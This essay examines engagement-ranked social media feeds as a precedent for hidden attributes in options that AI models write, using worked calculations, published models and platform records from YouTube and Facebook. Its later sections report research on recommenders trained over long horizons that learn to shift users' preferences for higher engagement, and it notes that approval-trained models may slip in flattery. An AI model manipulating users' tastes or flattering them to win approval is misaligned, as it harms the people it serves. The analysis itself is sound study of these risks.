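# Recommender Systems Trained on Engagement as a Precedent for Hidden Attributes in AI Proposals

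## How feeds are ranked, and what it means for an attribute to be hidden

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user from a large pool. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and social media companies built their services around the technique only in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X now order posts largely by predicted engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Critics say this kind of ranking filled feeds with outrage and sensationalism that users never set out to choose. Some of them see this as a warning about AI systems that write several options and leave a person to pick one.

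### From a pool of posts to a feed

A platform can fill a feed by listing the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, which requires no prediction. Researchers use this reverse-chronological feed as a baseline for judging a ranked one. Ranked feeds are more complex, but their basic design is simple and differs little between platforms. X's (2026) documentation for its For You feed describes one current version.

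The system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from a platform-wide search for posts similar to ones the user engaged with before. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this process through the code X released in 2025 and put the number of candidates at about 1,700 each time a user opens the feed. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

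Next, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Eleven of the actions count in a post's favour, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering and following the author. The other four signal displeasure: marking the post as uninteresting, muting, blocking and reporting. The model bases its estimates on behaviour, chiefly the user's past engagement.

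The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = weight(like) × P(like) + weight(reply) × P(reply) + … and so on for every action

It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the candidates and shows the top few, which are called the slate.

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a system weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a click on "not interested" at −20. Two posts compete for the top place, one explaining how to fix a leaking tap and the other saying that people who rent their homes should not have a vote. The table gives the model's probabilities as expected reactions per 10,000 showings.

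| Post | Likes | Replies | "Not interested" | Score per 10,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a tap | 100 | 10 | 1 | 100 + 100 − 20 = 180 |
| Renters and the vote | 30 | 50 | 10 | 30 + 500 − 200 = 330 |

The post about renters ranks first. Users like it less than a third as often and dismiss it ten times as often, but they are five times as likely to reply to it. With any reply weight below 6.25, the post about the tap would rank first. The numbers are invented, but a reply weight of 10 is plausible. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the documentation released with Twitter's code in 2023 listed a weight for replies 27 times that for likes. Platforms also change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, so the order of these two posts could change from one month to the next.

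The sum has no term for anger. Engineers chose a weight for replies, the model learned which posts draw replies, and ranking those posts higher also promoted anger. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and now relies on the model to learn relevance from users' histories. Even an older technique, matrix factorisation, can learn attributes that nobody has named. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that, given only a table of which users reacted to which videos, the method can recover attributes that correspond to "funny" or "informative", but it has no labels for them. A ranking system can therefore make an attribute more frequent even if nobody at the company has a word for it.

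Platforms have larger aims than replies, such as revenue and users who keep coming back, but those aims give little guidance about which post to show next. Platforms use engagement as a stand-in because they can record whether and how users react to every post on the screen. The choice of stand-in has consequences. The same essay attributes the spread of clickbait thumbnails on YouTube to the company's optimising for clicks, which it gave up in 2012 in favour of expected watch time. Engineers train the predicting model to be accurate, and the weighted sum then uses its predictions to favour posts likely to produce replies or watch time. A feed's training objective, meaning the quantity that engineers adjust a system to increase, is best understood as predictive accuracy and the weighted sum together.

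Two further features of the pipeline affect what users can notice. First, predictions are poor for any one person. According to the Knight essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. Over millions of users, however, the predictions are good enough to pick out what draws a reaction, so a tilt can be large across a platform and still hard to see in one person's feed. Second, X's model scores each post independently of the others, which keeps scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. The scoring steps that X describes include a penalty for repeated authors but no comparable penalty for a slate in which eight posts out of ten are angry.

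### What people do and what they say they want

Ranking by engagement uses people's behaviour as a guide to what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which a person reports when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for 806 users, along with the newest tweets from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

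What people say they want can differ from what they click on. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host's conclusion would probably have been right, but the host can't tell the two cases apart from the amount eaten.

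Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". When a post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next post before system 2 has considered whether to stop. The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, not to make a profit, but it can still go wrong because it assumes that users who stay longer are happier. The argument would therefore apply not just to platforms that sell advertising but to any well-meaning developer who learns what people want from how they react.

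The model also treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which is open to dispute. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches cooking contests may be describing who they would like to be, and may still have spent the evening well. A gap between the two kinds of preference shows that they conflict, but deciding which one a recommender should serve requires a further argument.

### When an AI model writes the options

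People now often ask an AI model for several garden plans, letters to a landlord or logo designs, read them and keep one. As with a feed, a generator produces a slate and a selector, here the person, chooses from it. A feed's generator has two parts, since people write the posts and the ranking system determines which of them reach the screen. An AI model does both jobs, so the person can choose only from what it writes.

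*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) includes a numbered list of fifty research ideas from an AI system. Idea 34 is to train a small network from fifty random starting points to find out which of them favour learning, and it has scores of 9 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Idea 35, on a different way of encoding position in the input, has scores of 9, 8 and 8. A person picking from this list would have the titles, sketches of experiments and scores, but could not learn from these what sort of idea the system tends to leave out.

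Developers commonly train such models on human reactions. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the model give more of the kind they preferred. Approval then plays the role that engagement plays in a feed.

### Three senses of "hidden"

A hidden attribute is a property of the options that the selector does not take into account when choosing. It does not have to be secret or deliberately concealed. Three different situations fit this definition.

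An attribute can be *unseen in the item*, meaning that the selector cannot detect it by looking at the option. This is sometimes true of ragebait. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of Japanese posts on X, defines ragebait by the writer's intention to provoke and the reaction the writer expects, as well as by its wording. A reader who sees a naive-sounding question about whether tipping is theft cannot tell from the text whether the writer is sincere. Similarly, an AI's draft business plan might put growth in the local market at 7.4% a year. If the model produced that figure without any source, the sentence would look the same as if it had a good one, and the reader would have to check the figure to find out.

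An attribute can also be *unseen in the aggregate*, meaning that the selector can detect it in any one option but cannot tell that the slate holds more of it than another slate would. Most people recognise an angry post. But if six of the ten posts on their screen are angry, they cannot tell that a reverse-chronological feed would have had three, because they never see that feed. A second feed makes comparison possible. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) could compare an engagement-maximising feed with an alternative, and one of them described the engagement-maximising feed as "more about shock value and entertainment". Similarly, a school might ask an AI model for eight ways to cut its energy bill and get six that involve buying equipment. The head teacher sees the purchase in each of the six. Even if she counts them, she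 may attribute the number to the nature of energy bills, since she has no slate from another generator for comparison.

Finally, an attribute can be *seen but not weighed*, meaning that the selector notices it but reacts by reflex, against a preference held on reflection. A user sees that the post about renters is bait and would rather have a feed without such posts, but replies anyway. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a person who opens a music service at work intending to listen to calm music. If other music keeps the session going for longer, the platform gains by playing it. In the paper's model, the listener can steer the system back only by making an effort to engage less with the music that holds their attention. Similarly, a novelist who wants blunt criticism might ask an AI for four critiques of a manuscript, notice that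 one is flattering, and keep that one.

If a person notices the anger in a post and, after thinking about it, wants it there, then the anger is part of what they chose and is not hidden in any of the three senses.

### The argument from precedent

With these terms the warning about AI proposals comes down to four premises:

1. The training objective raises the frequency of some attribute among the options.
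2. The selector does not take that attribute into account.
3. Choosing from the slate therefore fails to remove it.
4. AI generators trained on human reactions are like engagement-ranked feeds in these respects.

If all four hold, a person can choose freely among AI-written options and still pick one with an attribute that training put there and that the choice did nothing to filter out.

Premise 1 is a causal claim, but feeds might instead be angry because users follow angry people. Milli and colleagues recall the theory that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels, and later studies that found viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Mathematical models can show how an objective would increase an attribute, and company records can show what happened when engineers changed an objective. Audits measure amplification,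 which is how much more often a kind of content appears in a ranked feed than in a stated baseline. A reverse-chronological baseline controls for whom users follow, but it doesn't show whether users would have chosen the angrier posts from those accounts themselves. Experiments on what draws clicks address the related question of which attributes an engagement objective would reward.

Different senses of "hidden" call for different evidence for premise 2. Studies that test whether people can detect an attribute in an item, or a tilt in a slate, are relevant to the two senses in which the attribute goes unseen. Surveys that ask people whether they want what they clicked on are relevant to the third. A gap between clicks and survey answers is not evidence that the attribute went unseen, because a user who replies to a post and then says in a survey that they do not want such posts has evidently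 noticed something.

Premise 3 is nearly a matter of logic when the attribute can't be seen in an individual item. A selector who can't see an attribute will choose items that have it about as often as they appear in the slate, unless the attribute tends to accompany something the selector does care about. The premise is much less secure when the attribute is visible in each item and hidden only in the aggregate. People who dislike angry posts can skip them one at a time without ever knowing how many there were. Their choices then fail to remove the anger only if the slate offers few alternatives or if they have come to accept the usual amount of anger as normal. Experiments that change people's feeds and track what they then read, feel and believe come closest to testing this directly.

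Premise 4 extends the argument from feeds to AI proposals. X's ranking model is an adaptation of Grok-1, a language model, and Mark Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is merging language models with its recommendation systems, as Bekavac and Mayer report. This growing resemblance does not establish the premise, because it does not show what training on approval does to a drafted plan. Experiments that train language models on clicks, votes or ratings, and then measure which attributes the output gains, are more direct evidence. But they leave out the person evaluating the plans, and a manager who spends an hour comparing five plans may notice and weigh things that someone scrolling through a feed does not.

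## Mathematical models of how an objective shapes what people choose from

A short calculation can separate how much of an attribute an objective adds to a slate from how much of it a person's choice then removes. It can show which features of the ranking and of the choice affect the result. Its inputs are assumptions, so it cannot establish how sensational any real feed is.

### Ten items out of a thousand

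Suppose a pool holds 1,000 items, each with a quality, q, and a degree of sensationalism, s. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Users react to both, and an item's engagement is q + s. The system shows the ten items with the highest engagement.

Engagement is the sum of q and s, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest ten of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so engagement on the slate averages 2.65 × 1.41, or about 3.75. Since q and s contribute equally, each accounts for half of this, and the average s on the slate is about 1.87. Only about 3% of items in the pool are more sensational than that.

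A person now picks one item. The table compares four selectors, with averages over many repetitions.

| What the selector goes by | Slate | s of the pick | q of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quality | Ten most engaging | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| An unrelated trait | Ten most engaging | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Reflex (q + s) | Ten most engaging | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Best quality | Ten at random | 0 | 1.5 |

Someone who chooses by an unrelated trait, such as post length, gets the slate's average. Someone who picks by reflex takes the top item. The highest of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an engagement of 4.58 and an s of 2.29, so this person's choice adds to the ranking's effect.

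The person who picks for quality halves s without considering it. Most items on the slate barely scored high enough to be included, so their totals are similar, and an item with high quality needed little sensationalism to get in. Within the slate, each additional unit of q goes with about 0.8 less s, although the two are unrelated in the pool. The best of the ten items has a q about 1.14 above the slate's average, which puts its s about 0.94 below the average, at about 0.93.

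That benefit is easily lost. If engagement depended on s alone, the slate's average s would be 2.65, and choosing for quality would not lower it, because quality and s would be unrelated even within the slate. If q and s had a correlation of 0.5 in the pool, s would average 2.3 across the slate and 1.8 for the best-quality pick. With a correlation above roughly 0.8, choosing for quality would no longer lower s. Poor judgement also weakens the effect. A person whose errors in judging quality are as large as the spread of quality in the pool ends up with an s of about 1.3.

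Seeing the attribute also solves only part of the problem. Someone who dislikes sensationalism and picks the least sensational of the ten items still gets an s of about 0.7, because the ranking has left few calm items among them.

The ranked slate may still be better for the person than a random one. It offers a pick with twice the quality, 3.0 against 1.5, which outweighs the added sensationalism unless a unit of sensationalism does more harm than about 1.6 units of quality do good. A more telling comparison is with a slate ranked on quality alone, where the best pick would have a q of 3.2 and an s of 0. Platforms can't easily produce that slate because they mostly record reactions.

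Bits measure how much each stage of selection narrows the field, with one bit halving the number of candidates. The ranking cuts 1,000 items to 10, which takes log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. The person then picks one of the 10, which takes log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. The ranking therefore does two thirds of the narrowing and the person does one third. Someone who thinks about the ten items for an hour still contributes only 3.3 bits, unless they reject the whole slate and ask for another. The number of bits doesn't show which items a stage favors. The reflex selector and the quality selector both use 3.3 bits, but their picks differ in s by 1.4.

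The example holds a good deal fixed, including the pool, the ranking and the person's tastes. The published models let these vary.

### Long sessions that do the user no good

In the example, reflex and reflection differ only in the final pick. Kleinberg and colleagues let the impulsive system 1 and the forward-looking system 2 compete for control of a whole session. They use the word moreishness for the chance that an item hooks system 1 and keeps the user going. System 2's interest is limited, and the chance that it lasts beyond any given item is called the span. While it lasts, each item has a certain value to the user. Every item, wanted or not, also costs the user whatever else they could have been doing. On average, for a user who visits at all:

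session length = 1 / (1 − span) + moreishness / (1 − moreishness)

benefit = (value − cost) / (1 − span) − cost × moreishness / (1 − moreishness)

Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces the user's benefit. If an item has a value of 2 and a cost of 1, a span of 0.8 with no moreishness gives a session of 5 items and a benefit of 5. The platform can double the session to 10 items by raising the span to 0.9, which also doubles the benefit, or by raising moreishness to five sixths, which reduces the benefit to zero. Session length does not distinguish between these changes. Any further increase in moreishness would make the user stop visiting, so a platform that adjusts moreishness to lengthen sessions will see its figures improve until the user suddenly quits.

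Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this model, engagement can mislead in only two ways. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while offering less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. If little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. A platform can get some idea of which case applies from other data, such as surveys, the number of people who come back, or whether users leave as soon as the app suggests a break.

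In an extension of the model to slates of options, users glance over the options in random order and take the first one that appeals to system 1. System 2 can compare the options only if none of them does. If each option has a one-in-ten chance of appealing to system 1, users choose on reflex 10% of the time with one option and 65% of the time with ten. A longer slate gives users more bits to choose with but makes them less likely to choose on reflection. Maximising engagement tends to produce a longer slate than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it produces a shorter one.

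The model leaves out habit. It assumes that items do not vary systematically over a session and that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them. It is best read as a theoretical argument about what session data can reveal.

### Rankings that learn from earlier users

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a ranking that depends on what previous users clicked, liked and shared. Users want to learn a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with an estimate, and each news item reports one. Both kinds of estimate scatter evenly around the truth. Before clicking, users can tell which side an item is on but not how extreme it is. They mostly click on items that are on their own side and near the top of the list, and some then like or share what they have read. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, a like or share adds a further weight,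 w, and the next user sees the items in order of popularity.

Two assumptions about likes and shares drive the result. Users like or share only items close to their own view, and users with extreme views do it more often. Germano and colleagues base both on studies of political sharing online. In the long run, the clicks going to items of a given kind are then proportional to

(how common such items are) × (1 + w × their tendency to attract likes and shares)

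Suppose this tendency is 0.05 for a moderate item and 0.30 for an extreme one. If w is 0, both get the same number of clicks. If w is 20, the factors are 2 and 7, so the extreme item gets 3.5 times as many clicks, even though the pool contains no more extreme items than before.

Germano and colleagues prove that a higher w increases engagement, misinformation (the average distance between what people read and the truth) and polarization (the distance between what the two sides read). In a simulation, raising w from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. The proof assumes that an item's expected rank improves linearly with its popularity, an approximation they checked by simulation. It also requires the news to be no more spread out than users' own estimates.

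The result reverses if people with extreme views are no more inclined to share than anyone else. A higher w still increases engagement, but it reduces misinformation and polarization, because most users in the model hold views near the truth and their likes and shares raise the ranking of items near it. Germano and colleagues think this case fits sport and entertainment better than politics. The effect of an objective therefore depends on who reacts, so the same weights could worsen a feed's political news while improving its football coverage.

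They also compared surveys from Italy and the United States taken before and after Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in 2018. People who got political information online, especially from Facebook, moved towards more extreme positions relative to people who did not. This agrees with the model, but people in both groups chose their own news sources, and something else may have affected the groups differently in those years.

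### Creators who respond to the ranking

A ranking can also change which items are in the pool. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a recommendation by choosing how much to invest in quality and how much in gaming tricks, such as clickbait headlines or offensive wording. In the simplest case, engagement is quality plus gaming, which matches q + s in the worked example with gaming in place of sensationalism. Raising engagement takes less investment through gaming than through quality. But users dislike gaming and refuse any item that would leave them worse off than looking at nothing.

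Because of that refusal, creators can't rely on gaming alone. Suppose a user's benefit from an item is q − s/2 + 1. An item with an s of 4 then needs a q of at least 1 for the user to accept it, and an item with an s of 6 needs at least 2. Creators have no reason to provide more quality than the user requires. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users tolerate gaming equally and gaming takes money or effort, an item with more gaming than another has at least as much quality.

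In the worked example, choosing for quality removed some sensationalism because an item needed only one of the two to reach the slate. That benefit disappears when creators have adapted in this way, because quality and sensationalism then rise together. A person who looks for the highest-quality items finds them among the most sensational.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected. They used readers' ratings of how angry each author was to measure gaming, and the number of likes to measure quality. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. These results only weakly support the pattern. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, and anger may attract them directly, so the correlation does not necessarily mean that angry authors had put more work into their tweets. Experiments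 are a better way to determine whether writers adapt to what a ranking rewards.

In the model, engagement-based ranking also leaves users worse off than random recommendations if all users are alike and would get some benefit even from an item made with no effort. For example, when gaming takes no effort, creators competing for engagement add it until users get nothing out of the item, whereas under random recommendations they have no reason to add any. If there are two kinds of user whose tolerance for gaming doesn't differ too much, engagement-based ranking can do better than random. Making gaming take more effort lowers the quality users get, because creators still have to compete on gaming and spend more of their effort on it.

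Users in this model see both attributes perfectly before they accept an item, so nothing is hidden from them in any of the three senses. The objective still harms them because they can only accept or reject what the platform recommends. A bad slate is therefore not evidence that the people choosing from it overlooked something.

### What it takes to steer the system

Users might fight back by refusing tempting items, so that the system stops recommending them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* works out how far ahead they would have to plan for this to be worthwhile. Its listener who wants calm music at work must look ahead by more than

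value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of distracting music)

recommendations. If calm music is worth 10 to the listener and distracting music 5, the threshold is 2. If distracting music is worth 8, it is 5, and if it is worth 9, it is 10. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the preferred one, since each refusal gives up almost as much as a better recommendation would bring later. A listener who looks less far ahead than this plays the distracting songs every time, and the system keeps recommending them.

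The threshold applies when enough other users actually prefer the distracting songs that the system recommends them by default. If people like the listener are common enough, the listener only needs to refuse occasionally. The platform can also make this easier by letting listeners signal displeasure with little effort, such as an extra click. If the distracting songs are worth 8 and hold the listener twice as long as calm ones, and the click reduces the listener's payoff by 1, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

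These figures assume that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm fully knows how users behave. Real users would have to learn what items are worth to them by trial and error, which would presumably take longer. More importantly for hidden attributes, people can refuse only what they notice. A listener who sees the temptation and reacts by reflex can use the strategy, but it doesn't help against an attribute the listener doesn't see.

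### Could a recommender gain by changing what people want?

The models so far leave people's underlying tastes alone. A separate claim is that some recommenders have an incentive to change them.

In the thousand-item example, suppose a user comes to react twice as strongly to sensationalism, so that engagement becomes q + 2s. The top ten items now average 5.9 in engagement instead of 3.75. Their average s rises from 1.9 to 2.4, and their average q falls from 1.9 to 1.2. Suppose also that changing the user takes ten sessions of less engaging items, which average only 3. Those sessions lose 7.5 units of engagement in total, and the changed user's higher engagement makes up for the loss within four sessions. A system that maximises engagement over several months would score higher by changing the user in this way, while one that maximises only the next reaction would never accept the initial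 loss.

Reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training also used on language models, can give a recommender this longer horizon. The system adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over many steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders trained this way have an incentive to manipulate users, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. The paper cites work on such systems at YouTube and Meta, so the training method, at least, is not hypothetical.

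*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the system's measured performance, revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system behaves that way. None of these terms implies a motive. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but the score can also rise if its users become more predictable or the unpredictable ones leave. The incentive to change the users in these ways is present in many systems, but a training method that ignores the later effects of recommendations should keep it from being revealed.

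Krueger and colleagues tested whether the incentive to influence later results stays hidden during training, using a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The researchers trained programs only on the current round's score, so the programs should have learned never to cooperate. With the simplest training method, they almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large groups, cooperation became common, although the researchers had not changed the scoring. One standard learning method produced lasting cooperation in three runs out of five even without the outer loop.

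They also built a toy news recommender. Adding the outer loop made its predictions accurate sooner and made both the users' interests and the mix of users drift faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, the loop increased drift only for those that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the drift. Moving the programs between copies of their environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the recommender.

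If this carries over to real systems, training on immediate reactions does not by itself rule out the incentive. Engineers who train a ranking model on the next click but keep whichever version retains the most users over a year are arguably also running an outer loop.

Carroll and colleagues simulated the effect of the longer horizon. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and made users choose less randomly near two points on it. The long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, drove users' preferences towards a single spot. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-horizon recommender. The researchers then valued the same choices by users' original preferences. On that measure the short-horizon recommender scored 1.99 and the long-horizon one −0.08, so the items that kept the changed users engaged would have been worth almost nothing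 to them before their preferences changed.

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating such shifts before a system is deployed and penalising them in training. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 6.21 by users' original preferences and 5.28 on engagement. The penalty reduced engagement by nearly 30%, a loss they describe as slight but a company might not accept.

Both recommender experiments gave the system a way to change users' preferences by design. Krueger and colleagues programmed each recommended article to increase interest in its topic, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The simulations show that a learning system can find and use a way to change preferences where one exists. They don't show whether real users' preferences can be changed this way, or by how much. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022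 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Recommenders can shift preferences even without a long horizon. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an extended abstract, warned that short-sighted systems can also move preferences in undesirable ways. In the 2022 simulation, the short-horizon recommender pulled users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly. A change in a platform's users is therefore not evidence that its training rewarded changing them.

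A change of taste is not necessarily harmful. Krueger and colleagues point out that people also change their preferences in response to good arguments, which a recommender should not prevent. To tell good changes from bad, Carroll and colleagues compare users with their earlier selves and with users of a random recommender. Both comparisons are rough, as they acknowledge, because a system that kept everyone's tastes fixed would be a poor one, and a random feed influences people too.

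The models differ on whether a longer horizon makes things worse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users who get nothing from a platform stop visiting, so a system optimised for visits over a year would have an incentive to avoid moreish content. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* lists optimising for long-term returns among the ways to make things easier for users. Both views can be right about different systems. Much depends on whether it is easier to keep people coming back by serving their existing tastes or by giving them tastes that are easier to satisfy, and none of these models can settle that.

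For the claim to hold for a deployed recommender, its training or its engineers' choice between versions must reward engagement that comes long after the recommendation. The recommendations must also change tastes lastingly, in a direction that produces more engagement. This effect must be detectable above the ordinary noise in people's behaviour, since a system can't learn to use an influence that doesn't show up in its data. And changing tastes must increase engagement beyond what simpler improvements can achieve, such as better predictions of existing tastes. X's published scoring model estimates immediate reactions, so a long horizon would have to come from elsewhere, such as how engineers set the weights. A direct test would randomly assign similar users to a long-horizon or short-horizon recommender for some months, then offer everyone the same unranked selection. If the claim is right,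 users of the long-horizon system would have moved further towards tastes that are easy to satisfy.

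## What the platforms' own records show

A company that runs a feed can change the ranking for some users, leave it alone for others and compare the two groups. Engineers call the unchanged group a holdout. Such tests use the real system and very large numbers of people, but the companies publish few of the results, so outsiders depend on official statements, leaked documents and court cases.

A change of objective can also mean several things inside a company. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels. Executives set company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users. Teams have goals that they measure against a holdout, typically over six to twelve months. Engineers decide whether to launch a change after a test of a week or two, and they also set the weights in the ranking formula. A company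 can drop a metric at one level and keep it at another. The paper came from a one-day workshop for 18 people, including staff from seven platforms, and some of its authors worked at LinkedIn and Pinterest.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

YouTube originally designed its recommendations to produce views. In 2012 it told video makers that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch, and mentioned cleavage thumbnails as an example. Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building the recommender, gave another example in a 2021 post for YouTube. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a promising title and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. The next two videos also turn out to be fans talking. A system that counts views records three successes, although the viewer could discover each mismatch between title and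 video only by clicking.

In March 2012 YouTube began to favour suggested videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, and it extended the change to search later that year. Views fell by about 20%. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) says the drop happened in a single day. YouTube reported that total watch time rose immediately but gave no figure. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95.

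The drop in views suggests that the old objective had been producing many clicks that led to little watching. It doesn't show how much clickbait disappeared, because YouTube published no count from before or after. Some creators had already made their videos shorter so that viewers would finish them, or longer to collect more minutes, because they thought the system would reward it. YouTube warned that neither would necessarily help.

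Watch time soon drew complaints too. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company said it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. At the time, YouTube was working on a "quality watch time" metric, which it declined to discuss. Those complaints were opinions, but YouTube also measured the effect of demoting one kind of video. In 2015, three years after the change meant to fix clickbait, its staff noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Goodrow writes that watch time then rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. His earlier account, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, says watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, so the demotion would probably have looked like a failure in a two-week launch test.

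YouTube now also asks a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict other viewers' ratings. Goodrow concedes that satisfaction is not enough, since a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For such cases YouTube relies on human evaluators, and uses their judgements to train a system that identifies "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. After YouTube began demoting these videos in 2019, people in the United States spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The company could greatly reduce this attribute once it had named and measured it, but it had to overrule some viewers' ratings as well as their clicks.

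### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, according to internal documents described by Metz of CNN. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, would encourage interaction between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site but find that time more valuable.

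Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress and that journalists obtained in 2021. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues describe how the news site Gizmodo and a committee of outside experts selected and redacted the documents it published. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the reporters behind the early coverage of cherry-picking quotations and inventing bad motives for a company that had to make trade-offs. He offered no competing figures on ranking.

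*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) lists the points Facebook used to measure interaction. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. The points did not distinguish quarrels from friendly conversations. The article's main example is a BuzzFeed list of remarks that white people supposedly tend to make. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all of them counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multipliers.

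Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Facebook has conflicting measurements of what users thought of the change. In surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison with a holdout in which the change increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Another comparison, which surveyed 100,000 people, found no difference in general well-being after six months. Surveys without a comparison group also reflect everything else that happened that year, so the holdout results are better evidence of how users responded to the new ranking of a given pool of posts. But people in the holdout also saw posts from publishers who had adapted to the new system. If the change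 made posts angrier across the whole pool, the comparison would have missed that effect because both groups were exposed to it.

The documents on publishers suggest that this happened, though they contain more testimony than measurement. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain that divisive posts did well while stories about self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a stake in this, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

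In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers relayed complaints from political parties. The social media team of one unnamed Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of Facebook's ranking change. The admission is embarrassing, which makes the estimate more credible, but blaming Facebook also gives the party an excuse. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking.

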